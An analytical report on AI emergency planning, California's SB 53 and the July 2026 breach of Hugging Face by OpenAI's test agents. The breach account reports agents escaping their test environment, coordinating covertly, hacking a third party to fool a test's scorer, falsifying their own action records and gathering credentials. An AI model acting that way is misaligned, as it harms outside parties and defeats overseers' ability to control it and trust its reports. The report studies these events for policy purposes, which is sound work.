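Mengesha and colleagues want to turn such scenarios into a list of things a government must be able to do. They draw on methods called decision-making under deep uncertainty. Planners who use these methods test each policy against many possible futures, prefer policies that do acceptably well in most of them, and agree in advance on signs that would lead them to change the plan. For example, an engineer who doesn't know how far the sea will rise can build a dyke on foundations strong enough for a taller one, and plan to raise it when the water reaches a certain mark. Dutch flood planners and the US military both use methods of this kind.

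The same reasoning can apply to AI. Officials can ask who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented servers, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers it would need to have the servers shut down. They can do so without settling how likely such an escape is.

American emergency planners did something similar in the 2000s, when they derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios. Twelve of the 15 involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards terrorist attacks. Mengesha and colleagues therefore choose their scenarios by a fixed rule. They take four classes of threat and give each one three yes-or-no questions, or axes:

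| Threat class | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? | Does the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Do only a few actors have the AI? |
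| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do only a few actors have the AI? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations of answers for each class. In an invented cyber scenario, thousands of companies let AI agents repair their software, and the agents copy a faulty repair from one another until payment systems fail. The answers for this scenario might be no, no and yes. If the first answer were yes, the faulty repair would be sabotage, and the government would need investigators as well as engineers.

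The four classes could produce 32 scenarios, but the paper's full matrix has only 28, and one of its charts covers 29. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team picked the most severe, so the collection leans towards the worst cases.

### From scenarios to priorities

A capability is a function that a government applies to a target. "Contain × deployment", for example, means cutting off an AI system that people are already using. The team listed 65 of these pairs. For each capability in each scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

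- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute?

The rater then gives two scores from 1 to 3. The first, effectiveness, runs from making no noticeable difference (1) to changing the course of the crisis (3). The second, "externalities", measures the harm done by the government's own action. A 1 means the action takes only money and effort, and a 3 means it does damage lasting for years or hurts people who faced little of the original danger. Raters record their reasons before their scores. Each scenario also has a severity level, from 1 for a national crisis to 3 for an existential one.

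A government then chooses a decision rule, which sets the conditions that a capability must meet. Its result under the rule is the share of scenarios in which it meets them. The paper offers five rules:

| Rule | What the capability must do in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Apply, with effectiveness of at least 2 and externalities of no more than 2 |
| Decisive-only | Have effectiveness of 3 and externalities of no more than 2 |
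| Do-no-harm | Have effectiveness of at least 2 and externalities of 1 |
| Load-bearing | Be necessary, with effectiveness of at least 2 |
| Worst-case | Meet the load-bearing conditions in an existential scenario |

None of the rules uses the "deployable" gate. That answer identifies which of the chosen capabilities a government must build in advance.

A small matrix with invented ratings can show how the choice of rule affects priorities. The two capabilities in it are coordinating government agencies and cutting off the servers that an AI system runs on. E stands for effectiveness and X for externalities.

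| Scenario | Coordinate agencies | Cut off servers |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals attack hospitals with an AI model that anyone can download | E = 2, X = 1 | E = 1, X = 2 |
| A terrorist releases a pathogen after getting help from AI | E = 2, X = 1 | Not applicable |
| An AI model escapes onto rented servers | E = 2, X = 1 | E = 3, X = 2 |

Cutting off servers does little against the criminals, who can run their copy of the model somewhere else, and it comes too late to stop the pathogen. Under the no-regret rule, coordination scores 100% because it meets the conditions in all three scenarios, while cutting off servers meets them only in the third and scores 33%. Under the decisive-only rule, cutting off servers still scores 33%, but coordination scores 0% because it helps without changing the course of any crisis. A government would therefore start with coordination if it wants something useful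 in most emergencies, or with the ability to cut off servers if it wants to be able to stop an escape.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and none more than twice. They made the ratings themselves, without a panel of outside experts. They say the rankings are tentative and meant mainly to show what the method could do.

Institutional mobilisation (bringing the right public bodies into the response) and joint action with other countries led under most of the rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which containing a deployed AI system came top. It met the rule's conditions in 32% of scenarios, while institutional mobilisation met them in just 4%. If the team used 28 scenarios, these shares amount to nine scenarios and one.

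The authors suggest that if the order stays stable in a full study, a government could act before settling how much risk it is willing to accept. But the rules overlap so much that some agreement is inevitable. Any capability that passes the do-no-harm or decisive-only test in a scenario also passes the no-regret test, and the worst-case rule is a stricter version of the load-bearing one. A broad capability such as mobilising institutions can also be expected to help in many emergencies.

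Loss-of-control scenarios needed the most capabilities. In at least one, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government with 11 of those 12 might still fail. Some of the other scenarios needed only a few. But 12 is the maximum, and the definition of "necessary" makes high numbers more likely, because it includes any capability that something else in the response depends on. The choice of which 13 capabilities to rate may also have affected the results. One scenario about concentration of power, "Winning the AGI Race", had no indispensable capabilities. The authors suspect that either their list has a gap or emergency measures can't solve the problem.

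The pilot also compared what each class of threat would require with what a competent government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could do more. Twelve of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation. These results fit the complaint that the register neglects sudden AI emergencies, but the people making that complaint also produced the results.

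The team compared its scenarios with the science office's five worlds and found that each scenario could happen in at least two of those worlds. Most of the scenarios could not happen in the world called Slow Burn, and they fit best in the one called Take-Off. The scenario library is therefore most useful to a government that expects AI to keep advancing quickly.

In a full study, a single rater would need about 300 hours to assess all 1,820 combinations of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, at ten minutes each. The paper also tests language models as raters, but says that someone must first check their judgements against those of experts.

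### The case for putting likelihood back

The method weights every scenario equally, so a remote danger counts as much as a common one. In the small matrix above, the escaped AI model accounts for a third of the result. If a planner instead weighted the three emergencies by likelihood, giving the hospital attack 90%, the pathogen 9% and the escape 1%, the score for cutting off servers under the no-regret rule would fall from 33% to 1%. A finance minister who had funded that capability because of the first figure could reasonably feel misled.

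Mengesha and colleagues reply that anyone can add weights once the matrix exists. They left weights out because weighting brings back the predictions that the method is meant to avoid. They also concede that equal treatment is not neutral, since the mix of scenarios then determines how much each threat counts. A threat class with eight of the 28 scenarios gets 29% of the total weight, however improbable it is. The team's preference for severe scenarios also favours extreme dangers.

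The objection has little force against the cheapest recommendations. The proposal recommends that governments name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and check that officials have working contacts at AI companies and allied regulators. Both steps cost little and would help in many emergencies, so a government can justify them without estimating how likely each crisis is.

The method also doesn't compare financial costs, which matters for expensive capabilities. A capability costing £10 million and one costing £10 billion can both score 1 for externalities if neither harms anyone else. The authors accept that their matrix produces an order of priority and not a budget. A planner who wants to spend billions on containing rogue AI still needs some view of how likely it is. She could follow the practice of decision-making under deep uncertainty by trying several sets of weights and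 checking whether the same capabilities stay near the top. If the order changes with every set, the government's choice depends on a probability that nobody knows.

Governments need someone to act on even a good list of capabilities. Governments increasingly require AI companies to report serious incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues note that these rules assume an office able to investigate a report, contain the problem and repair the damage. In Britain, the Cabinet Office led the 2026 capabilities assessment with help from the science office, but they found no body responsible for working out what an AI emergency would require across departments.

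## California's SB 53: a law that requires catastrophic-risk assessment

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires the biggest AI companies to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and its requirements took effect in January 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and others had already written up their methods voluntarily, but a company that breaks its own published rules now risks a fine.

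### What the law counts as catastrophic

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

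- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage.

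These thresholds are far lower than those of existential risk researchers, who define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least about 800 million people. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, which is the law's threshold for deaths.

An invented incident can show where the boundaries lie. A company is testing an unreleased model, which it trained with twice the computing power needed for the law to apply. The model breaks out of its test environment and, with nobody supervising it, locks the computers of a hospital chain. Sixty patients suffer serious injuries because doctors can't see their records, and repairs cost $300 million. This meets the definition. More than 50 people are hurt, so it doesn't matter that the damage is below $1 billion, and the model has both carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded its developer. Small changes to the story can alter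 the answer:

| Change to the incident | Still within the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is hurt, but repairs cost $1.2 billion | Yes | The damage is enough without any injuries |
| Nobody is hurt, repairs cost $300 million and the chain's shares lose $5 billion in value | No | Lost share value doesn't count |
| Two unrelated attacks injure 30 people each | No | The harm must come from a single incident |
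| A criminal directs the model through every step | Probably not | A person is supervising, and the model obeys its user |
| The company used a quarter as much computing power | No | The model is too small for the law to apply |

SB 53 probably doesn't cover a cyberattack, however large, in which people stay in charge and AI does the technical work. It does cover a biological attack of that kind, because expert-level help from AI is enough to qualify. The law probably also leaves out a market crash caused by AI trading agents, because agents that sell bonds as their owners intended haven't evaded anyone's control or committed a crime.

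The word "foreseeable" raises the same problem that Carpenter and colleagues raised about insurance, because a company can't assess a danger that nobody there has thought of. But courts usually ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, so a company couldn't excuse itself just by not looking. Published scenarios may therefore matter legally, since a disaster is harder to call unforeseeable once someone has described it in print.

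### Who must comply, and with what

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total. 50,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 23 days to reach that threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

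| Duty | Who has it | Who receives the document | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | The public | Review every year; publish and justify major changes within 30 days |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments | The public | By the model's release |
| Summary of assessments of risk from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
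| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | 15 days after discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the use of outside assessors, and the chance that a model used inside the company will evade its overseers. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of them. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. Since a company must then follow its framework, a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise very little.

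Companies can also black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they aren't mentioned in the penalty clause.

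SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on the company's response. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who is covered. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

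### What survived from SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried a tougher bill the year before. According to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), SB 1047 would have created an oversight board, made safety testing mandatory and exposed AI companies to legal liability. Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in a state bill. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

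That objection also applies to SB 53, which covers only large, frontier developers, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes. The main difference is that SB 53 requires less of them. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended letting companies design their own safeguards while the government checks their claims. The following month, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on that advice, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The new bill kept SB 1047's focus on catastrophic harm, along with written safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing centre. It dropped the oversight board, the compulsory tests and the new liability.

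The legislature weakened the bill again that September to satisfy its opponents, including two business associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Anthropic supported the bill. The table uses descriptions by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection to compare the final law with the summer version.

| Provision | Summer 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
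| Casualty threshold | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Protected | Not protected |

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the tech industry. Halving the casualty threshold, however, strengthened the bill by bringing more disasters within the definition. Another late change, which attracted less notice but later proved important, limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that hurt someone.

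### New York and the European Union

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that by October 2026 New York and Illinois had also enacted frontier AI laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Its start date is January 2027.

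The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses the term "systemic risk" and has no casualty threshold. It lists four risks that companies must always assess. Three of them, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, resemble those on California's list, while the fourth, harmful manipulation of people, is not in SB 53. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it helps companies meet are binding.

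### The first year

Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Two months later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI, which had written the framework, denied this and said the wording was ambiguous.

A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said that the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

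- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- developers lose control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

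Nobody had died or been injured, so the main open question under SB 53 was whether the breach counted as the fourth kind of incident. Herbosch (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the EU's AI Act, although future incidents may not be. California's law excludes most near misses, which are often the best available evidence about disasters that haven't happened yet.

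The attorney general, Rob Bonta, turned to other state laws. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Either could cost the company far more than $1 million.

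The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, refused to give investigators full details of its incidents, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled yet. The public learned the figure of more than 80 from the lawsuit. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start publishing anonymised summaries until January 2027.

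### More work for analysts

Under SB 53, large AI companies continually need people who can think through disasters. The companies must decide which capabilities would be dangerous, assess each new model before its release and update the state every few months. The state needs analysts too. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that officials must decide how detailed the frameworks should be and which incidents deserve attention first. The report also calls for California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

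The White House accord of September 2026 adds to this demand. The AI companies that signed it agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. That is several years earlier than the compulsory audits California's legislature dropped, which would have begun in 2030. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that hires a lenient auditor, or none, faces no fine under it. The auditors will also need a standard to check the companies against, and the frameworks published under SB 53 are an obvious place to start.

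### Criticism from both sides

Some critics think laws of this kind address the wrong dangers. Bareis and colleagues report the criticism that SB 1047 and similar proposals steered American debate towards speculative threats and away from the harms AI already causes. They object to SB 1047's stated concern with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Their review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk found many bold claims with little support, and little attention to the power of big technology companies.

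That is a fair criticism of much of the academic literature, but a weaker one of SB 53. The review left out the technical work that researchers publish outside journals, and it didn't measure how legislators spend their time. California also regulates more ordinary problems, and already required developers to publish information about their training data. In SB 53's findings, the legislature named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as its main concerns, and presented the law as a way to learn more about them. A year later, AI agents had hacked a company without anyone telling them to. Researchers have run experiments on the separate question of whether attention to catastrophe crowds out other concerns.

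Others complain that SB 53 demands paperwork but forbids almost nothing. A developer can publish an assessment that finds a serious danger and still release the model if its framework allows this. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Hugging Face case supports that warning, because OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim and California had no mandatory report to act on.

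The legislature acknowledged in the law that transparency has limits and that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. Singer and colleagues defend starting with disclosure. They think a government should first make companies produce evidence, because AI changes so quickly that early rules may be wrong, but waiting leaves the public exposed. This defence works only if companies must report the most informative events.

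Pho reports that Wiener himself says Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that even OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the breach. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes a proposal by Bonta and a state senator for "speed limits" on AI development. SB 53 requires officials to review its definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only those that determine which models and companies it covers. Widening the definition of a critical safety incident would take a new law.

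## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the demand that followed

About 700 of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Until then, people planning for a loss of control had worked mainly from invented cases and laboratory tests.

### What the agents did

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the breach back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in a shared software store asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but others began leaving messages in the store too, and some got online. One OpenAI team saw signs of this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not realise what had been going on. They rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July the agents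 had a new message board.

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its usual safeguards. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, also took part. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that roughly 1,200 of about 10,000 agents joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

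Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions between 9 and 13 July, as Dubach (2026) explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents reached five customer datasets, a database, internal credentials and some source code. They also got into accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models.

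Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI to its own agents. On 21 July, about a week after the attack peaked, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible and called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident".

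METR and Redwood Research reported on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI published its own report, that the agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had at first believed that they were looking for the answers to the test. But within hours of finding one another, the agents had learned to produce correct answers without solving the problems, and they wanted to fool the scorer into accepting those answers. Some also altered the records of what they had done. These efforts gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had got its answer.

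The test's difficulty seems to have contributed. It had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI's report leaves out the agents' exact instructions, so outsiders can't judge how far the wording encouraged the agents to persist. OpenAI also limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the events of 7 to 13 July.

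### From a breach to a catastrophe

The breach showed that AI agents could do some things that had been hypothetical. Hundreds of agents coordinated without permission, got past the controls of a leading AI company and attacked another company for a test score. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task, but continued. By the time OpenAI began shutting the tests down on 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

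Other facts make the breach less alarming. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking task and relaxed the safeguards that might have stopped them. The agents often got in one another's way, and Hugging Face contained them with help from its own AI tools. Most of the agents' effort went into the test, but OpenAI found that some had abandoned their own problems and were collecting access and credentials for the group's general use, which is closer to the behaviour in takeover scenarios.

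A simple threat model for a catastrophe caused by escaped agents has three steps, each of which depends on the one before:

chance of catastrophe = chance that agents escape × chance that nobody notices in time × chance that they then do catastrophic harm

Suppose that in June a planner had given these three steps invented probabilities of 10%, 20% and 0.1% for the coming year, for a combined probability of 0.002%. After the breach she might raise the first to nearly 100% and the second to 50%, which would make the combined probability about 0.05%, or 25 times higher. But the breach gives her little reason to change the last figure, which is the one people disagree about most. Someone who shared her other estimates but put the last step at 10% would now get a combined probability of about 5%.

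OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". About a week after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken out of tests, and had hacked three organisations.

### An employees' letter and a resignation

Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details within three days of its admission. Employees of AI companies, 1,134 of them, published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The letter had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

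Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, not for a pause. According to The Decoder, they argued that companies are close to automating AI research, that capabilities may then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that OpenAI endorsed the aim and wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

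The industry was divided. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists several rival statements from the same week. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open models, which he said gave defenders more tools. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that giving many people access to superintelligence would prevent a few companies and governments from controlling the future.

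Much of the public first paid attention on 8 September, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He had worked for about three years in total at OpenAI and then Anthropic, which he resigned from after four months. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

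### Letters, a hearing and calls to slow down

Two days after Coxon's post, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. Both cited the Hugging Face breach (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). That week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. By the end of the month, OpenAI said it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties.

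On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower development. He warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Nobody could score this as a forecast, because "could" and "in as little as" make it compatible with any outcome. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed that AI development should slow down. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) describes the four biggest AI companies endorsing a slower pace within nine hours. President Trump was unmoved and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

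Hawley's subcommittee, which oversees disaster management, held its hearing on 30 September under the title "Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Hawley had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before.

The five witnesses agreed that there was a problem but differed about what it was. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, said that models were improving faster than researchers' tools for monitoring them. He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies throughout development. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, was more concerned about people using AI to attack infrastructure. He said that AI had mostly made familiar attacks quicker and easier, and described an AI-assisted attack on a Mexican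 water utility that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He added that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly.

Hawley was planning a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, wanted Congress to consider strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If an agent crashed an emergency department's computers and patients suffered, the hospital would have to prove recklessness under Hawley's approach, but only that the agent had caused the damage under Ohm's. Ohm also pointed out that criminal hacking laws usually require intent, which is hard to establish when no person meant to hack anything.

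Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, described a future in which companies put AI systems in charge of building other AI systems and people know only what the systems tell them. His *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. In November, his group moved that forecast to an earlier date. He complained that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI, with six days on site. He also noted that the models involved had apparently done reasonably well on alignment tests.

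Besides more transparency, he recommended that AI companies cut the share of their computing power used for AI research from about half to, for example, 10%. In Ryan Greenblatt's model of research progress, cutting experimental compute to a fifth while keeping the same labour would reduce the rate of progress to about 48% of what it was (0.2^0.45). The slowdown might be greater, since AI labour also runs on computing power.

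Senators disagreed mostly about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared the worry that limits could put the United States at a disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government which censors the internet so heavily would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy. But a government could restrict the public use of agents and still race to build better models in secret.

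The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed the White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said that Congress could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments.

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation built on five elements:

- risk assessments
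- testing and auditing
- "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees
- speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without check
- government powers to pace the most advanced AI

The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

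### Why demand rose

Demand was already growing before the breach because of what new models could do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) dates the change to 7 April, when Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. The announcement pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. According to LawAI, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that it had also motivated her to support a federal AI safety bill. Her statement is unusually direct evidence because she was explaining her own decision. In June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* urged governments to act.

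The breach gave politicians something specific to investigate. On 3 September the lawmakers behind three state AI laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which said that reports of agents hacking companies had thrown the need for protection "into sharp relief". Hawley and Van Hollen named the breach in their letters, and it was the main example at the hearing. The breach's influence on "Pacing the Frontier" is less certain. That letter appeared a week after OpenAI's admission, but it is about automated research, which had worried many of the signatories for years.

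Coxon's warning seems to have affected when lawmakers acted. Hawley's investigation began seven weeks after OpenAI's admission but only two days after Coxon's post. Congress is usually away for much of August, which accounts for part of the delay. The Associated Press wrote that lawmakers "appear to be responding" to Coxon as well as to the breach. Sanders was already working on a bill, so he may only have chosen a favourable week to announce it.

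Other insiders had said much the same as Coxon and attracted far less attention. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 got about a million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests two explanations. By September many Americans already disliked the AI industry because of its data centres. Coxon's post may also have set off an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for what happens when a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. The post's 115 million views are evidence of demand for such warnings, but they don't help establish whether AI is dangerous, because a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

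The polls that Lichtenberg cites are about data centres. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about higher electricity prices. Opinion turned against the centres in February and March 2026, before Mythos or the breach. Voters who object to data centres because of their electricity bills may welcome rules on AI, but their objection does not show that they want anyone to study how AI could kill people.

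There is less evidence that the election caused the rise in demand. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, after almost everything described here had happened. Candidates may have taken up the issue in September because the election was near, but the timing doesn't prove it, since Coxon's post and new details of the breach appeared in the same weeks. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer's post-election analysis, concluded that AI seemed to have decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The election may therefore affect what Congress does in 2027 more than it affected the earlier demand.

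### Who gains from alarm

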